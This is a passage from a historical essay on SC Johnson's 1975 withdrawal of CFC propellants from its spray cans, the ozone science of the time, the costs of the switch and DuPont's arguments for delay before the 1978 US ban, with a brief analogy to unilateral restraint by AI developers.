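# SC Johnson's 1975 withdrawal from CFC aerosols and the 1978 US ban

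## Spray cans, CFC propellants and the ozone warning of 1974

In June 1975 SC Johnson, an American maker of furniture polish, air freshener, insecticide and other household products, announced that it had stopped using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in its spray cans. No law yet required any firm to do so. CFCs are stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A year earlier two chemists had warned that they could rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, which would let more of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light reach the ground. In March 1978 three US agencies banned CFC propellants in nonessential aerosols, which included most deodorants, hair sprays and household sprays.

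SC Johnson's withdrawal was an act of unilateral restraint, in which one firm gives up a profitable practice before law or agreement binds its competitors. Whether the move helped bring about the ban, or the ban would have come anyway, is much the same question people now ask about restraint by a single AI developer. In the CFC case, the answer depends a good deal on the chemistry of spray cans, which determined which companies could easily drop CFCs.

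### How a spray can works

In *Aerosols and Alternatives*, Roberts (1983), who was then working for SC Johnson's British subsidiary, lists five parts of a spray can: a container, a valve, a protective cap, the product and a propellant. The propellant is usually a gas kept liquid by pressure. Some of it evaporates into the space above the product, and this vapor presses down on the liquid. When the user pushes the button, the valve opens and the vapor forces the mixture of product and liquid propellant up a thin tube and out through the nozzle. Outside, the pressure drops so suddenly that the propellant boils at once and breaks the stream into a fine mist. Inside, more liquid propellant evaporates to fill the space left by the spray, so the pressure stays roughly steady until the can is nearly empty.

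A good propellant therefore has to boil below room temperature, but not so far below that it could rupture the can. It has to mix with the product without spoiling it or corroding the metal. It also has to be safe to breathe in small amounts and, ideally, nonflammable.

The two main CFC propellants were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂), which DuPont, the largest producer, sold under the name Freon. According to *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a joint report by US government agencies in the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, CFC-11 boils at about 75°F. At 70°F its vapor pressure is slightly below atmospheric pressure, so it can't propel a product on its own. CFC-12 boils at −22°F and at 70°F exerts 70 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. By blending the two, a company could set this pressure anywhere between 1 and 70 pounds per square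 inch to suit the product.

The magazine Resources, looking back after the ozone controversy had broken out, credited CFCs with a steady and very fine spray, no smell or stain, a long shelf life and one of the least toxic ratings of any chemical. They also did not burn, even in blends with a lot of flammable solvent. (The low toxicity had its limits. The task force noted severe injuries and deaths after deliberate exposure, but left such hazards to other regulators.)

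Hydrocarbon propellants (propane, butane and isobutane) behave in much the same way inside the can. They too have low toxicity, and they cost less. Roberts thought they were probably the cheapest propellants available, even after being refined to remove their smell. But they are flammable, so the task force warned of a possible "blowtorch effect" and advised against using them in any personal products. The fire risk was real, though part of the task force's information on substitutes came from DuPont, which sold CFCs.

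Compressed gases such as nitrogen, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide avoid that risk, and nitrogen is also cheap and nontoxic. But nitrogen barely dissolves in the product, so nothing boils off at the nozzle and the spray comes out in large drops. The pressure also falls as the can empties, which leaves some product at the bottom. Carbon dioxide dissolves better, though not well enough for a fine mist, and it can corrode pinholes in an unlined can if the formula contains water. These gases suited cheese spread, dessert toppings, starch and windshield de-icer, but sprays made with them were wet and cold on skin or hair.

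The remaining option was a hand pump, which needed no propellant. Pumps produced larger droplets, tired the finger, and let in air that could spoil some products. But they cost buyers only two-thirds to three-quarters as much as CFC-propelled equivalents for the same amount of active ingredient, according to preliminary figures from the consultancy Arthur D. Little that the task force reported.

Price differences between propellants had little effect on the total cost of a spray can. In a typical British cost breakdown that Roberts gave, the propellant made up about 9 percent of the cost of a finished can, compared with 37 percent for the empty can and 15 percent for the valve.

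### Which products used CFCs

The best propellant depended on what else was in the can. Many household sprays contained water, and hydrocarbons mixed into a water-based product did not burn. This removed the main objection to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than CFCs. Most household products therefore used propellants other than CFCs, as did about 85 percent of insecticide sprays, where hydrocarbons had already become the main propellant.

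CFCs were harder to replace in hair spray. Hair spray holds hair in place with a synthetic resin, typically dissolved in alcohol, which evaporates and leaves the resin as a film. Alcohol is flammable, and replacing nonflammable CFCs with butane would have made the mixture more so. DuPont sold a grade of CFC-11 with a trace of nitromethane to stop the propellant from reacting with the alcohol. CFCs were also hard to replace in antiperspirants, because buyers wanted a fine, dry mist that the nonflammable alternatives could not produce.

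US companies filled roughly 2.9 billion non-food spray cans in 1973. The task force printed the trade association's count by product and, separately, Arthur D. Little's preliminary estimates of where the CFC propellant went. Put side by side, they look like this:

| Product group | Cans, 1973 (millions) | Share of cans | Share of CFC propellant released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (deodorant, hair spray, shaving cream and so on) | 1,495 | 52% | 93% |
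| Household (cleaners, air fresheners, polishes and so on) | 725 | 25% | 3% |
| All other (insecticide, paint, automotive, industrial) | 650 | 23% | 4% |

Hair care products accounted for 44 percent of the propellant released, and deodorants and antiperspirants for another 42 percent. The two sets of figures come from different years and may not classify every product the same way, but the gap is too wide for those differences to matter much. A company that mostly sold polish and air freshener had far less to lose by giving up CFCs than one that mostly sold hair spray, and its withdrawal would also reduce emissions by far less.

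The task force could not judge how many of the hundreds of CFC products on the market could switch to hydrocarbons without losing quality, because companies kept their recipes secret. It did report that one unnamed major producer had switched all its products except indoor foggers, fungicide sprays for ornamental plants and dry antiperspirants.

### The layers of the industry

The aerosol supply chain included several kinds of company, and some depended on CFCs more than others.

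Six US companies made CFCs: DuPont, Allied Chemical, Union Carbide, Pennwalt, Kaiser and Racon. DuPont owned a little over 40 percent of their combined capacity. At least 48 more companies made CFCs in other countries. World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1973, excluding the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, was 1.7 billion pounds, about half of it American.

A second group of companies made the cans and valves, which aerosols needed whatever propellant they used. The US can makers included American Can, Continental Can and Crown Cork, and a few specialist firms made the valves.

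Fillers then put the product and the propellant into the can. In the usual method, as Roberts described it, a machine adds the product and sets the valve in place, a second head sucks out the air and crimps the valve to the rim, and a third forces liquid propellant in through the valve under high pressure. The sealed can then passes through a hot water bath that reveals leaks. Some fillers worked under contract for other companies, while others filled only their own brands. For a filler, changing propellants mostly meant changing equipment and, with hydrocarbons, taking precautions against fire.

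Marketers owned the brands, and many hired contractors to fill the cans. SC Johnson formulated, filled and sold its own products, so it controlled the contents as well as the brand. Retailers, at the end of the supply chain, stocked CFC and CFC-free cans together. The task force wanted the CFC cans labeled, partly so that makers of CFC-free cans would not suffer for a problem they had not caused.

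The industry said that more than a million American jobs connected with CFCs were at stake. Two-thirds of those were in refrigeration and air conditioning, many of them in sales, service and contracting. The estimate for aerosols was 53,000 jobs, including 25,000 in filling cans and only 5,000 in making propellant and supplying the companies that made it.

CFC producers had the most to fear from a switch, because a marketer whose product worked with butane could buy that instead. DuPont told the task force that even a substitute with known manufacturing technology would take about five years to bring to market and require about $100 million for raw-material plants. A completely new compound, it said, would take longer and cost $120 million to $150 million.

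### The Rowland-Molina hypothesis

F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the warning in the journal *Nature* in June 1974. Their argument started from the fact that CFCs react with almost nothing, the same property that made them good propellants.

Most chlorine compounds that people release do not last long in the lower atmosphere because rain washes them out or they react with other gases and break down. But CFCs barely dissolve in water or react with other gases. Chemists used laboratory data on the reaction that removes most such gases to estimate that CFC-12 would last at least 330 years in the lower atmosphere and CFC-11 at least 1,000. With nothing to remove them, the molecules slowly mix upward into the stratosphere, which begins 8 to 16 kilometers above the ground.

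Above about 25 kilometers they meet ultraviolet light that the air below would have blocked. This light breaks the CFC molecule apart and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom to form O₂ and release the chlorine. The net effect is O + O₃ → 2 O₂. The two reactions remove one ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that might have formed another, while the chlorine acts as a catalyst and is not used up.

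Because the cycle releases the chlorine atom each time, a small amount of chlorine can destroy a large amount of ozone. An atom continues through the cycle until it meets a molecule such as methane and takes a hydrogen atom from it, forming hydrogen chloride (HCl). Hydrogen chloride does not destroy ozone and can drift down to where rain removes it, although a collision with a hydroxyl radical (OH) may free the chlorine to react with ozone again. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, gave a figure of about a thousand ozone molecules destroyed per chlorine atom before capture, and Resources gave about ten thousand.

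Ozone is always forming and breaking down. Sunlight splits ordinary oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone, while several natural reactions destroy it. Human activity hardly affects how fast ozone forms, so an added cause of destruction lowers the level at which formation and destruction balance. The task force estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would let about 2 percent more harmful UV-B radiation reach the ground. In the United States, this would eventually add about 6,000 cases a year (range 2,100 to 15,000) of the common, rarely fatal skin cancers to the roughly 300,000 existing cases.

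### The evidence in spring 1975

The task force described what was known in mid-May 1975, a few weeks before SC Johnson's announcement. The first half of the hypothesis had good support. Researchers had measured CFC-11 in the lower atmosphere hundreds of times, and the amounts roughly matched industry's total releases, which suggested that nothing near the ground was removing it. Aircraft samples had also found CFC-11 in the lower stratosphere, where its concentration fell with height relative to sulfur hexafluoride, another very stable industrial gas. This decline may have been the first atmospheric evidence that ultraviolet light breaks up CFCs as predicted, but different release histories for the two gases could also have explained it. Hydrogen chloride increased with height, as expected if something higher up was releasing chlorine.

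In the theory, two substances destroy ozone, chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide, but nobody had yet detected either in the stratosphere. The task force called measuring them the most crucial need.

No one had observed the damage itself either. Ozone varies by 25 percent between seasons at middle latitudes. Over the northern hemisphere, it had apparently risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970 and then fallen by 1 or 2 percent, probably for natural reasons. Because of these variations, scientists would need to see an average drop of 5 to 10 percent lasting several years before they could blame human activity with any confidence.

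The estimates of ozone loss came from models. The government had just spent more than $20 million studying whether exhaust from supersonic aircraft would harm the ozone layer, so several groups already had models to which they could add chlorine. Their best estimate was that CFCs had already removed between 0.5 and 1 percent of the ozone, possibly as much as 2 percent. Even if all releases stopped, the loss would keep growing for about a decade, to between 1.3 and 3 percent, and recovery would take a century or more. If releases continued at the 1972 rate, the eventual loss would be about 7 percent. Rowland held to a range of 7 to 13 percent.

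The groups' results agreed to within a factor of two. This agreement is a little less reassuring because they all used Rowland and Molina's measurements of how CFCs absorb light and the same recommended reaction rates, so an error in those inputs would have affected all their results. The task force observed that the models agreed more closely than expected, given the uncertainty in each one.

Lubkin reported that a new value for the reaction that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride raised the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.4, and that new values for two other reactions then cut it by about half. Rowland argued that the changes roughly canceled out. Together, they leave about 70 percent of the original figure, a real reduction but well within the existing range of predictions.

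Other gaps in knowledge could have mattered more. An unknown process might have been removing chlorine from the stratosphere, or natural sources might have been supplying so much that CFCs added little. Carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that may have had some natural sources, was also suspected of destroying ozone, with an estimated loss of 0.5 to 2 percent. Estimates of the effects on crops and climate were largely guesswork. The task force still concluded that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern," since even the most optimistic calculations indicated some ozone loss. By the time instruments could detect a decline, the air would already hold enough CFCs to deepen it for another decade.

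### Why aerosols became the first target

Propellants accounted for a little over half of US CFC production, and refrigeration and air conditioning for about 28 percent. The rest went into foams, solvents and smaller uses. Those shares understate sprays' contribution to the problem, because refrigerators keep their CFCs sealed for years while spray cans release them with each use. By the task force's figures, propellants made up at least 477 million of the roughly 650 million pounds that escaped each year during use, or nearly three-quarters. According to Resources, home refrigerators produced less than 1 percent of worldwide releases.

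Sprays were also easier to give up than refrigerants. Industry representatives knew of no suitable alternative for most refrigeration that ran on CFC-11 and CFC-12. The older refrigerants, ammonia and sulfur dioxide, were poisonous and corrosive, and a different CFC-type fluid would have required redesigned equipment. Environmental groups and regulators could hardly ask households to go without refrigerators, but a ban on CFC hair spray would mean switching to a pump. Deodorants and antiperspirants without propellant had already sold well for years.

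## What SC Johnson did in June 1975 and what it cost

Samuel C. Johnson Jr., known as Sam, was the fourth generation of his family to run SC Johnson, then better known as Johnson Wax. He had built much of its spray-can business. He joined the company in 1954 as assistant to his father, the president, and took charge of new products the following year. His department launched Raid insecticide and Glade air freshener, and Pledge furniture polish came soon after, all in spray cans. By 1975 he was chairman and chief executive, and he had a great deal to lose if the public turned against spray cans. The company was then the fifth-largest maker of aerosols in the United States, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

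### The announcement

On June 17, 1975, he announced his decision: "Effective today, our company has removed all fluorocarbon propellants from our production lines." The quotation comes from *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, a history on SC Johnson's website.

The company took out full-page newspaper advertisements that summarized some of the science and explained that not all aerosols contained CFCs. It said in its New York Times advertisement that it was acting in the interest of its customers and the public during "a period of uncertainty and scientific inquiry." It also announced that its cans would carry a new label reading "Use with confidence," followed by an assurance that the can held "no freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer."

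The word "claimed" was well chosen. Sam Johnson said only that the company's own scientists had confirmed that, as a hypothesis, it "may be possible" that CFCs were destroying ozone, which was a fair reading of the evidence that spring. The website history is less cautious and describes him as feeling that the evidence was "clearly mounting." In a press release, SC Johnson (2007) called the research "yet unproven," which is closer to what Sam Johnson said at the time.

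The company's New Zealand subsidiary gave the same reason for acting. It said that September that it had no conclusive evidence about CFCs but had decided in the public interest not to wait for confirmation. The Press' *Aerosol changes* (1975), a short report in the Christchurch newspaper, carried the statement.

SC Johnson also had a commercial reason to drop CFCs and to publicize the decision. By mid-1975 all spray cans were under suspicion, and shoppers could not tell from the outside which ones contained CFCs. If the company had dropped CFCs quietly, it would still have lost any customers who gave up sprays altogether. The label gave those customers a reason to stay. Sam Johnson made much the same point when he promised people who liked the convenience of aerosols that they could keep depending on them. The label also directed blame at CFCs, which SC Johnson did not make, and used DuPont's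 trade name for them.

His public-spirited reasons may still have been sincere. He could have worried about both the ozone layer and sales of Pledge, and in June 1975 both were reasons for dropping CFCs.

### Whether the evidence was good enough

Eight years later, Roberts, whose thesis SC Johnson's British subsidiary sponsored, wrote that the ozone warning's effect on the aerosol industry had been "out of all proportion" to its validity and proven consequences. He complained that journalists had treated a hypothesis as established fact and left readers thinking that all aerosols were bad. He was criticizing everything that had happened to the industry since 1974, including lost sales and new worries about fire, rather than his employer's decision in particular. But his criticism applies to that decision too, since SC Johnson was among the companies that reacted most strongly.

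In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981 (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995, and SC Johnson cites the prize as proof that Sam Johnson was right to stop using CFCs.

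The prize shows that the hypothesis was correct, but in 1975 a well-informed person could reasonably have expected it to fail. Whether a company should have acted on it then depends on what acting would have cost. A company that dropped CFCs would have wasted the cost of switching if they turned out to be harmless, but if they turned out to be harmful, every year of delay would have added gas that stayed in the air for decades or longer. An expensive switch needed stronger evidence, but a cheap one made sense even if the hypothesis had only a modest chance of being right, and most of SC Johnson's switch was probably cheap.

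### When the CFCs left the cans

Taken literally, the June 17 statement meant the company had already finished converting its factories. Other descriptions are vaguer. NJIT says the company announced it "will stop" using CFCs, and *A Walk Through History*, a US Environmental Protection Agency timeline, says it announced a "corporate phaseout." These are one-line entries written long afterward, so the difference in tense may mean nothing.

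The New Zealand report is better evidence because it was written at the time. On September 7, nearly twelve weeks after the announcement, the subsidiary there still had one aerosol to reformulate without CFCs. Sam Johnson's "production lines" were therefore probably the American ones, with subsidiaries elsewhere following over the next few months. SC Johnson now says it banned CFCs from its aerosols "worldwide" in 1975, which may well be true, although the change was not complete on June 17.

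The statement also covered only production, and the new labels were only a plan. Warehouses and shops would still have held cans that the company had filled earlier, so a customer could have bought an SC Johnson spray containing CFCs that summer.

Even so, the company had moved quickly. Rowland and Molina had published their warning only a year before, and a new formula takes a long time to test. Roberts gives a work plan that the British subsidiary drew up in 1983 for sprays powered by compressed air. It allowed six months to check that the products and containers were compatible and another six months for consumer trials, and production would have taken longer still. Changing the propellant in an existing can is simpler than developing a new dispenser, but doing it for a whole product range in a year would have been hard if the chemists had been starting from nothing.

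### How much CFC the company gave up

By 1975 SC Johnson had about twenty years' experience with hydrocarbon propellants, the main substitute for CFCs. In his table of aerosol inventions, Roberts credits "S.C. Johnson and Others" with 1950s patents on hydrocarbon propellants in polishes, air fresheners and other household products. The company dates its first water-based aerosols to 1955. These suited hydrocarbon propellants, which did not burn when mixed into a water-based product.

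This makes part of the website history misleading. The company was already patenting uses for hydrocarbons when Sam Johnson was a junior executive. Yet the history lists the savings from hydrocarbons among the benefits of his decision to give up CFCs, and says that company scientists "found" propane and isobutane to be a winning substitute. This wording suggests that they discovered this after his decision.

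To judge the sacrifice, we most need to know what share of the company's cans still contained CFCs just before the announcement. The company doesn't give this number in its website history, its 2007 press release or its history of the British subsidiary, but industry figures for 1973 allow a rough estimate. They imply that the average household can released about one-fifteenth as much CFC as the average personal one. If a household spray that used CFCs held about as much of them as an average personal spray, roughly 7 percent of household sprays used CFCs. The share was about 15 percent among insecticides, the other large part of SC Johnson's range.

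A company with a typical mix of polishes, air fresheners and insecticides would therefore have used CFCs in roughly one can in ten. SC Johnson's actual share could have been lower, because it started using hydrocarbons early. It could also have been higher if the company sold many antiperspirants, or if each of its CFC sprays held only a little of the gas, since the same amount would then have been spread over more cans. But only a very unusual product range would have brought its share close to that of a hair spray company.

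The federal task force also described an unnamed major producer that by that spring still used CFCs only in foggers, plant fungicides and dry antiperspirants. SC Johnson fits this description fairly well, since it was a big insecticide maker that also sold antiperspirants, at least in Britain, but the match is only a guess. If it is right, the June announcement dealt with the last few products in a switch that was otherwise complete.

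### What the switch cost and saved

SC Johnson says it "ultimately saved millions of dollars on aerosol production" because propane and isobutane were among the cheapest gases available. But Roberts wrote that converting from CFCs to hydrocarbons required "substantial investment" and that reformulating products in 1976 had caused many marketers considerable problems.

The two accounts can both be true, because hydrocarbons cost less per can but a factory has to spend money before it can use them safely. Roberts lists leaking gas lines, shrink-wrapping machines, static electricity and warehouse problems as causes of fires at aerosol plants. Storage was a particular worry because a forklift could puncture a can, a spark could light the leaking gas, and the heat would then burst other cans and feed the fire. Some cans could take off like rockets. Larger companies divided up their warehouses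 and installed extensive sprinkler systems, but he thought many smaller ones either had not understood the danger or could not afford the equipment. Even in 1983, fewer than half of Britain's aerosol manufacturers could fill cans with hydrocarbons.

A company that already filled most of its cans with hydrocarbons had paid many of these costs years earlier. It had the gas tanks and trained staff, and only had to use them for a few more products. This probably applied most in the United States, where hydrocarbons had long been common. In Britain, about 70 percent of aerosols still contained CFCs in 1976, and in the early 1980s SC Johnson's subsidiary there was still researching how to make hydrocarbon sprays less flammable.

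The claim to have saved millions is plausible, but only over several years. In the typical British can that Roberts priced, the propellant cost 1.2 pence, or 2 to 3 US cents at the exchange rates of the period. Even if the substitute had been free, SC Johnson would have had to convert about 40 million such cans to save $1 million. As the fifth-largest American maker, it can't have filled more than a fifth of the country's 2.9 billion non-food aerosols, or about 570 million a year. If 7 to 15 percent of those had contained CFCs, it could have saved at most about $1 million to $2 million a year. The actual savings would have been smaller, because the company's market share was surely below a fifth and hydrocarbons were not free. Savings on cans filled abroad would raise the estimate, as would a higher price for CFCs than for the propellant in the British example.

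If "millions" means much more than this, the company may be counting what it saved by using hydrocarbons in products like Pledge. It would have saved that money even without any concern about the ozone layer. Each product the company had switched before 1975 reduced both what it gave up that June and what it could have saved as a result of the decision.

Hydrocarbons were cheaper than CFCs. Andersen and colleagues write that the alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry later led its own switch, with government support. SC Johnson had therefore most likely kept CFCs only in products where hydrocarbons worked badly or were hard to use safely. For those products, the company had to accept a worse spray, spend money on a better formula, or stop selling them.

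### The markets it left

According to SC Johnson, dropping CFCs forced it out of the aerosol business in several countries where they were "mandated," and it put aerosols "on hold" in others that had no suitable substitute. The website history mentions only the lack of alternatives. Neither account names the countries or gives the amount of business lost. The phrase "on hold" suggests that the company returned to some of these markets once it had a replacement.

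The company gives more detail about Britain, where it says it gave up antiperspirants even though it was the market leader. If so, this was the most expensive part of the decision that anyone has described. Antiperspirants were hard to convert, and a household-products company could not simply reuse its formula for furniture polish. Buyers wanted a dry mist, and some of the sprays contained powder. Roberts explains that powder in a hydrocarbon can brought a risk of static electricity, which could set fire to a leaking can. He knew of only one serious incident, but the industry took the danger very seriously.

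His figures for the British business are consistent with a withdrawal. In the 1981–82 financial year, personal care brought in only 2.4 percent of the subsidiary's consumer sales, nearly all from shampoo and conditioner, compared with 47 percent for furniture care and 29 percent for air fresheners. By then, managers most wanted to build personal care into a third major business, so if the company had given up a leading antiperspirant a few years earlier, it would have had good reason to regret it.

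Other evidence fits the claim less well. Roberts also wrote that the subsidiary had "not been particularly successful to date" in personal care, which is odd if it had recently led the British antiperspirant market. Perhaps he meant only its current products, or the company had led just one part of the market. SC Johnson's published history of the subsidiary praises the 1975 decision and says it won the company an envied reputation for conservation, but it doesn't mention the loss of antiperspirants, a sacrifice the company would have had good reason to include. The claim may still be true, but it rests on the company's word, without sales figures to support it.

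Leaving a market also probably did less for the ozone layer than switching propellants, even though the company gave up more by leaving. When SC Johnson replaced the CFCs in a can with hydrocarbons, the customer got a similar product and the CFC emissions from that can disappeared. After it left the British antiperspirant market, other companies could still sell its former customers antiperspirant made with CFCs, although some of those customers may have switched to a roll-on.

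### What family ownership made easier

SC Johnson was, and still is, privately owned by the Johnson family, so Sam Johnson did not have to explain a drop in British sales to outside shareholders or worry about the announcement's effect on a share price. He could also decide quickly. That mattered in June 1975, when the decision was unpopular with other executives and with many people in his own company.

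Sam Johnson seems to have thought about the company's long-term reputation. SC Johnson's company profile *Sam Johnson* quotes him as saying that what will remain of companies is their effect on society and on the environment where they operate. Running a business on that principle is easier when your children will be the next owners. His son Fisk, who later became chairman and chief executive himself, still defends the CFC decision as the right thing at the right time.

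The family was patient with other parts of the business too. In the 1970s, SC Johnson bought several companies that made boats, tents, fishing tackle and other leisure goods. Roberts reports that most of them were unprofitable for nearly the whole time the company had owned them, and that some were still losing money in 1983. Shareholders in a public company might have demanded a sale much sooner.

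But SC Johnson still cared about profit. Its corporate plan called for new businesses to earn an operating profit of 15 to 20 percent, and Roberts classed two diving and boating subsidiaries as unsatisfactory because they earned only about 12 percent. The family could afford to give up some income for a principle, or in the hope of long-term gains from its reputation, but giving up a product that brought in half the company's revenue would have been far harder.

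The products SC Johnson sold probably mattered more than who owned it. A family-owned hair spray company would have had to reformulate nearly everything it made, with no good substitute ready, and even a very public-spirited owner might have waited for more evidence. Private ownership was not necessary either, since Gillette, a publicly traded company, soon turned away from CFCs as well.

Private ownership also makes the company's story harder to check. Unlike a public company, SC Johnson did not have to report its sales and profits each year, and such reports might have shown a large loss in British antiperspirants or a large saving on propellant. Almost everything known about the cost of the decision therefore comes from the company itself, mostly from publicity material produced decades later, when it had good reason to stress both how much it gave up and how well the choice turned out.

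### Whether it was first

SC Johnson says that it was among the earliest companies to come out publicly against a harmful ingredient, and that it was the first to ban CFCs from its aerosols worldwide. The 2007 press release makes neither claim about CFCs and says only that the company acted three years before the US ban.

The stronger claim has some outside support. Andersen and colleagues write that SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry before Gillette and "Menon," almost certainly the deodorant maker Mennen. The NJIT timeline lists no earlier company either. But SC Johnson bought full-page advertisements, and historians who rely on press coverage are likely to miss a small company that changed its formula earlier without announcing it.

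SC Johnson was not the first to sell sprays without CFCs. Most American household sprays and insecticides already used other propellants. Because hydrocarbons were cheaper, some companies had begun switching to them from CFCs before anyone connected CFCs with ozone in 1974. If the task force's unnamed producer was another company, at least one large competitor had also removed CFCs from nearly all its products before June 1975.

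Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in the same month as SC Johnson's announcement, and a federal task force had just concluded that CFCs might have to be restricted nationally. The company acted before any law required it to, but anyone reading the newspapers could see that such a law might be coming.

SC Johnson seems to have been the first large company to publicly give up CFCs in all its aerosols because they might damage the ozone layer. No source mentions an earlier case. The company's chemists had done much of the technical work in the 1950s. In 1975, Sam Johnson gave a public reason for finishing it and used a label to tell shoppers to look for the difference.

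## How rivals, chemical producers and retailers responded

Thirteen days after Sam Johnson's announcement, DuPont bought almost a full page of The New York Times to argue for waiting. In the advertisement, which Lubkin quotes, the company wrote that no experimental evidence yet showed CFCs had depleted the ozone layer. It argued that even if the hypothesis was right, nothing significant would happen in the three years scientists needed to settle the matter. DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard.

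The advertisement may have been a response to SC Johnson, as its date suggests, but Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division had already made the same argument on April 30 to a Nevada Assembly committee considering a ban on aerosol cans. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975), Coffman asked the legislators to wait two or three years and promised results by the end of 1977. He also said DuPont would voluntarily withdraw its products if the studies showed that they harmed the ozone layer.

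SC Johnson and DuPont both described the science as unsettled that June, but they had very different amounts to lose. SC Johnson stopped using CFCs while scientists studied the question, and DuPont kept selling them.

### What DuPont stood to lose

Other large consumer-products companies followed SC Johnson and together put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's regulatory strategy.

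DuPont was also expanding. The sponsor of the Nevada bill gave the committee a New Times magazine article reporting that the company was spending more than $100 million on a factory in Corpus Christi, Texas, that would double its Freon output by 1980. The article quoted the division manager Raymond McCarthy on the ozone warning: "I have faith in the biosphere acting to preserve life." The article was alarmist, with its talk of doomsday by 2000, but its account of the factory fits what came later. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a CFC industry with too much capacity once demand for aerosols fell, which prevented DuPont from raising its prices.

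DuPont's public arguments concerned jobs as well as science. A company spokesman estimated in 1975 that businesses directly tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. That was about a fifth of the jobs figure that industry gave the federal task force, so the two estimates must have used very different definitions of which jobs depended on CFCs. Neither is a good guide to the effect of a ban on CFC sprays, which the industry itself estimated at 53,000 jobs.

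DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, probably influenced the tone. Shapiro, a lawyer who took over in 1974, thought that publicly fighting every environmental law did the chemical industry more harm than good. In 1976 he had a senior executive help Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. A promise to stop production if the evidence went against CFCs suited that approach and let DuPont keep making them in the meantime.

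### The arithmetic of delay

DuPont gave a fuller version of the argument in 1976. Richard Ward, who worked on aerosol propellants at the company, explained its position to people from the cosmetics business in *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, a talk printed that summer in the magazine *Perfumer & Flavorist*. Hair sprays and deodorants used most of what DuPont sold for aerosols, so the company could not risk losing this audience.

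Ward argued that putting off a decision until 1978 would have little effect. DuPont calculated that the extra CFCs released worldwide would reduce ozone by at most a further 0.5 percent in the mid-1980s, after which the layer would recover. American aerosols alone would account for just over 0.1 percent. Ward compared this to moving about eight miles south, since ozone naturally thins toward the equator. He called the effect insignificant and said no instrument could detect it.

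The numbers themselves are reasonable. The American aerosol share is roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent with the United States making about half the world's CFCs and putting about half of those into aerosols. But an effect too small to measure in the atmosphere can still matter when it affects 200 million people. At the rate the federal task force had estimated, a lasting ozone loss of 0.5 percent would add about 3,000 skin cancers a year in the United States, and the American aerosol share would add about 600. Most of these cancers would have been curable, and Ward's listeners might still have thought the wait worthwhile. The eight-mile comparison doesn't help settle that, because it describes the risk to one person.

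The chemistry gave Ward better grounds for caution. Researchers' calculations had recently begun to include chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine and so interrupts the cycle that destroys ozone. Nobody yet knew how much this would lower the predicted ozone loss. The National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the evidence for the government, had postponed a report due around April 1976 to account for the compound. Ward expected the new chemistry to shrink the estimates still further.

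DuPont's Coffman told the Nevada committee that a state ban would achieve nothing, because Nevada released only a sixteenth of 1 percent of the world total. He said federal action made more sense and that Congress was already considering bills. The New Times article in the committee's file noted that both bills then before Congress required at least two years of study before any ban. By 1976, Ward reported, CFC companies opposed the state bills and supported an amendment to the Clean Air Act that would require the government to find probable harm before restricting CFCs.

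A national rule would have done more than fifty state rules, and any single state could have argued that its own emissions were trivial. But DuPont's preferred approach kept CFCs on sale the longest and put the burden of proof on the government.

The pledge to stop production had a similar weakness, because DuPont did not say how much ozone loss would count as a hazard or who would judge whether the evidence was good enough. Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the Food and Drug Administration's final environmental impact statement of February 1978, reports that the National Academy confirmed the risk in September 1976 and thought some regulation almost certain to be necessary. The Academy also recommended waiting up to two years before deciding, to reduce the uncertainty. DuPont could read this as support for its timetable, and it went on making CFCs. It had not, strictly speaking, broken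 its pledge, but the pledge did little to protect the ozone layer.

### Research and replacements

Nineteen producers, six of them American, funded a research program through the Manufacturing Chemists Association, with DuPont's Frank Bower as head of its technical panel. Lubkin reports that they would commit $1 million to $1.2 million by the end of 1975, and Ward later put the 1975 figure at more than $1.5 million. By comparison, the federal government spent $14.2 million on related stratospheric research in the 1975 fiscal year, and DuPont was spending at least $100 million on its Texas factory.

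The research was genuine. The companies sponsored an instrument to measure chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which was the measurement the federal task force most wanted and the one most likely to confirm the theory. Some of their interest predated the controversy. In 1972 DuPont had invited other producers to a meeting on what happened to CFCs in the environment, and Andersen and colleagues credit the program that grew out of it with at least $20 million of research over the years. They add that private funding sometimes came faster than public funding.

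But they also write, citing several histories of the controversy, that industry worked behind the scenes against federal funding for ozone research likely to produce findings against CFCs. If both claims are right, companies were paying for good science that they could monitor while discouraging research outside their oversight.

DuPont was meanwhile looking for replacements for CFCs. Ward described this as a contingency plan, with aerosol propellants near the top of the list. The idea was to add a hydrogen atom to the molecule, because hydroxyl radicals in the lower atmosphere can pull that atom off and start to break the molecule up. Much less of the compound would then get high enough to release its chlorine near the ozone layer.

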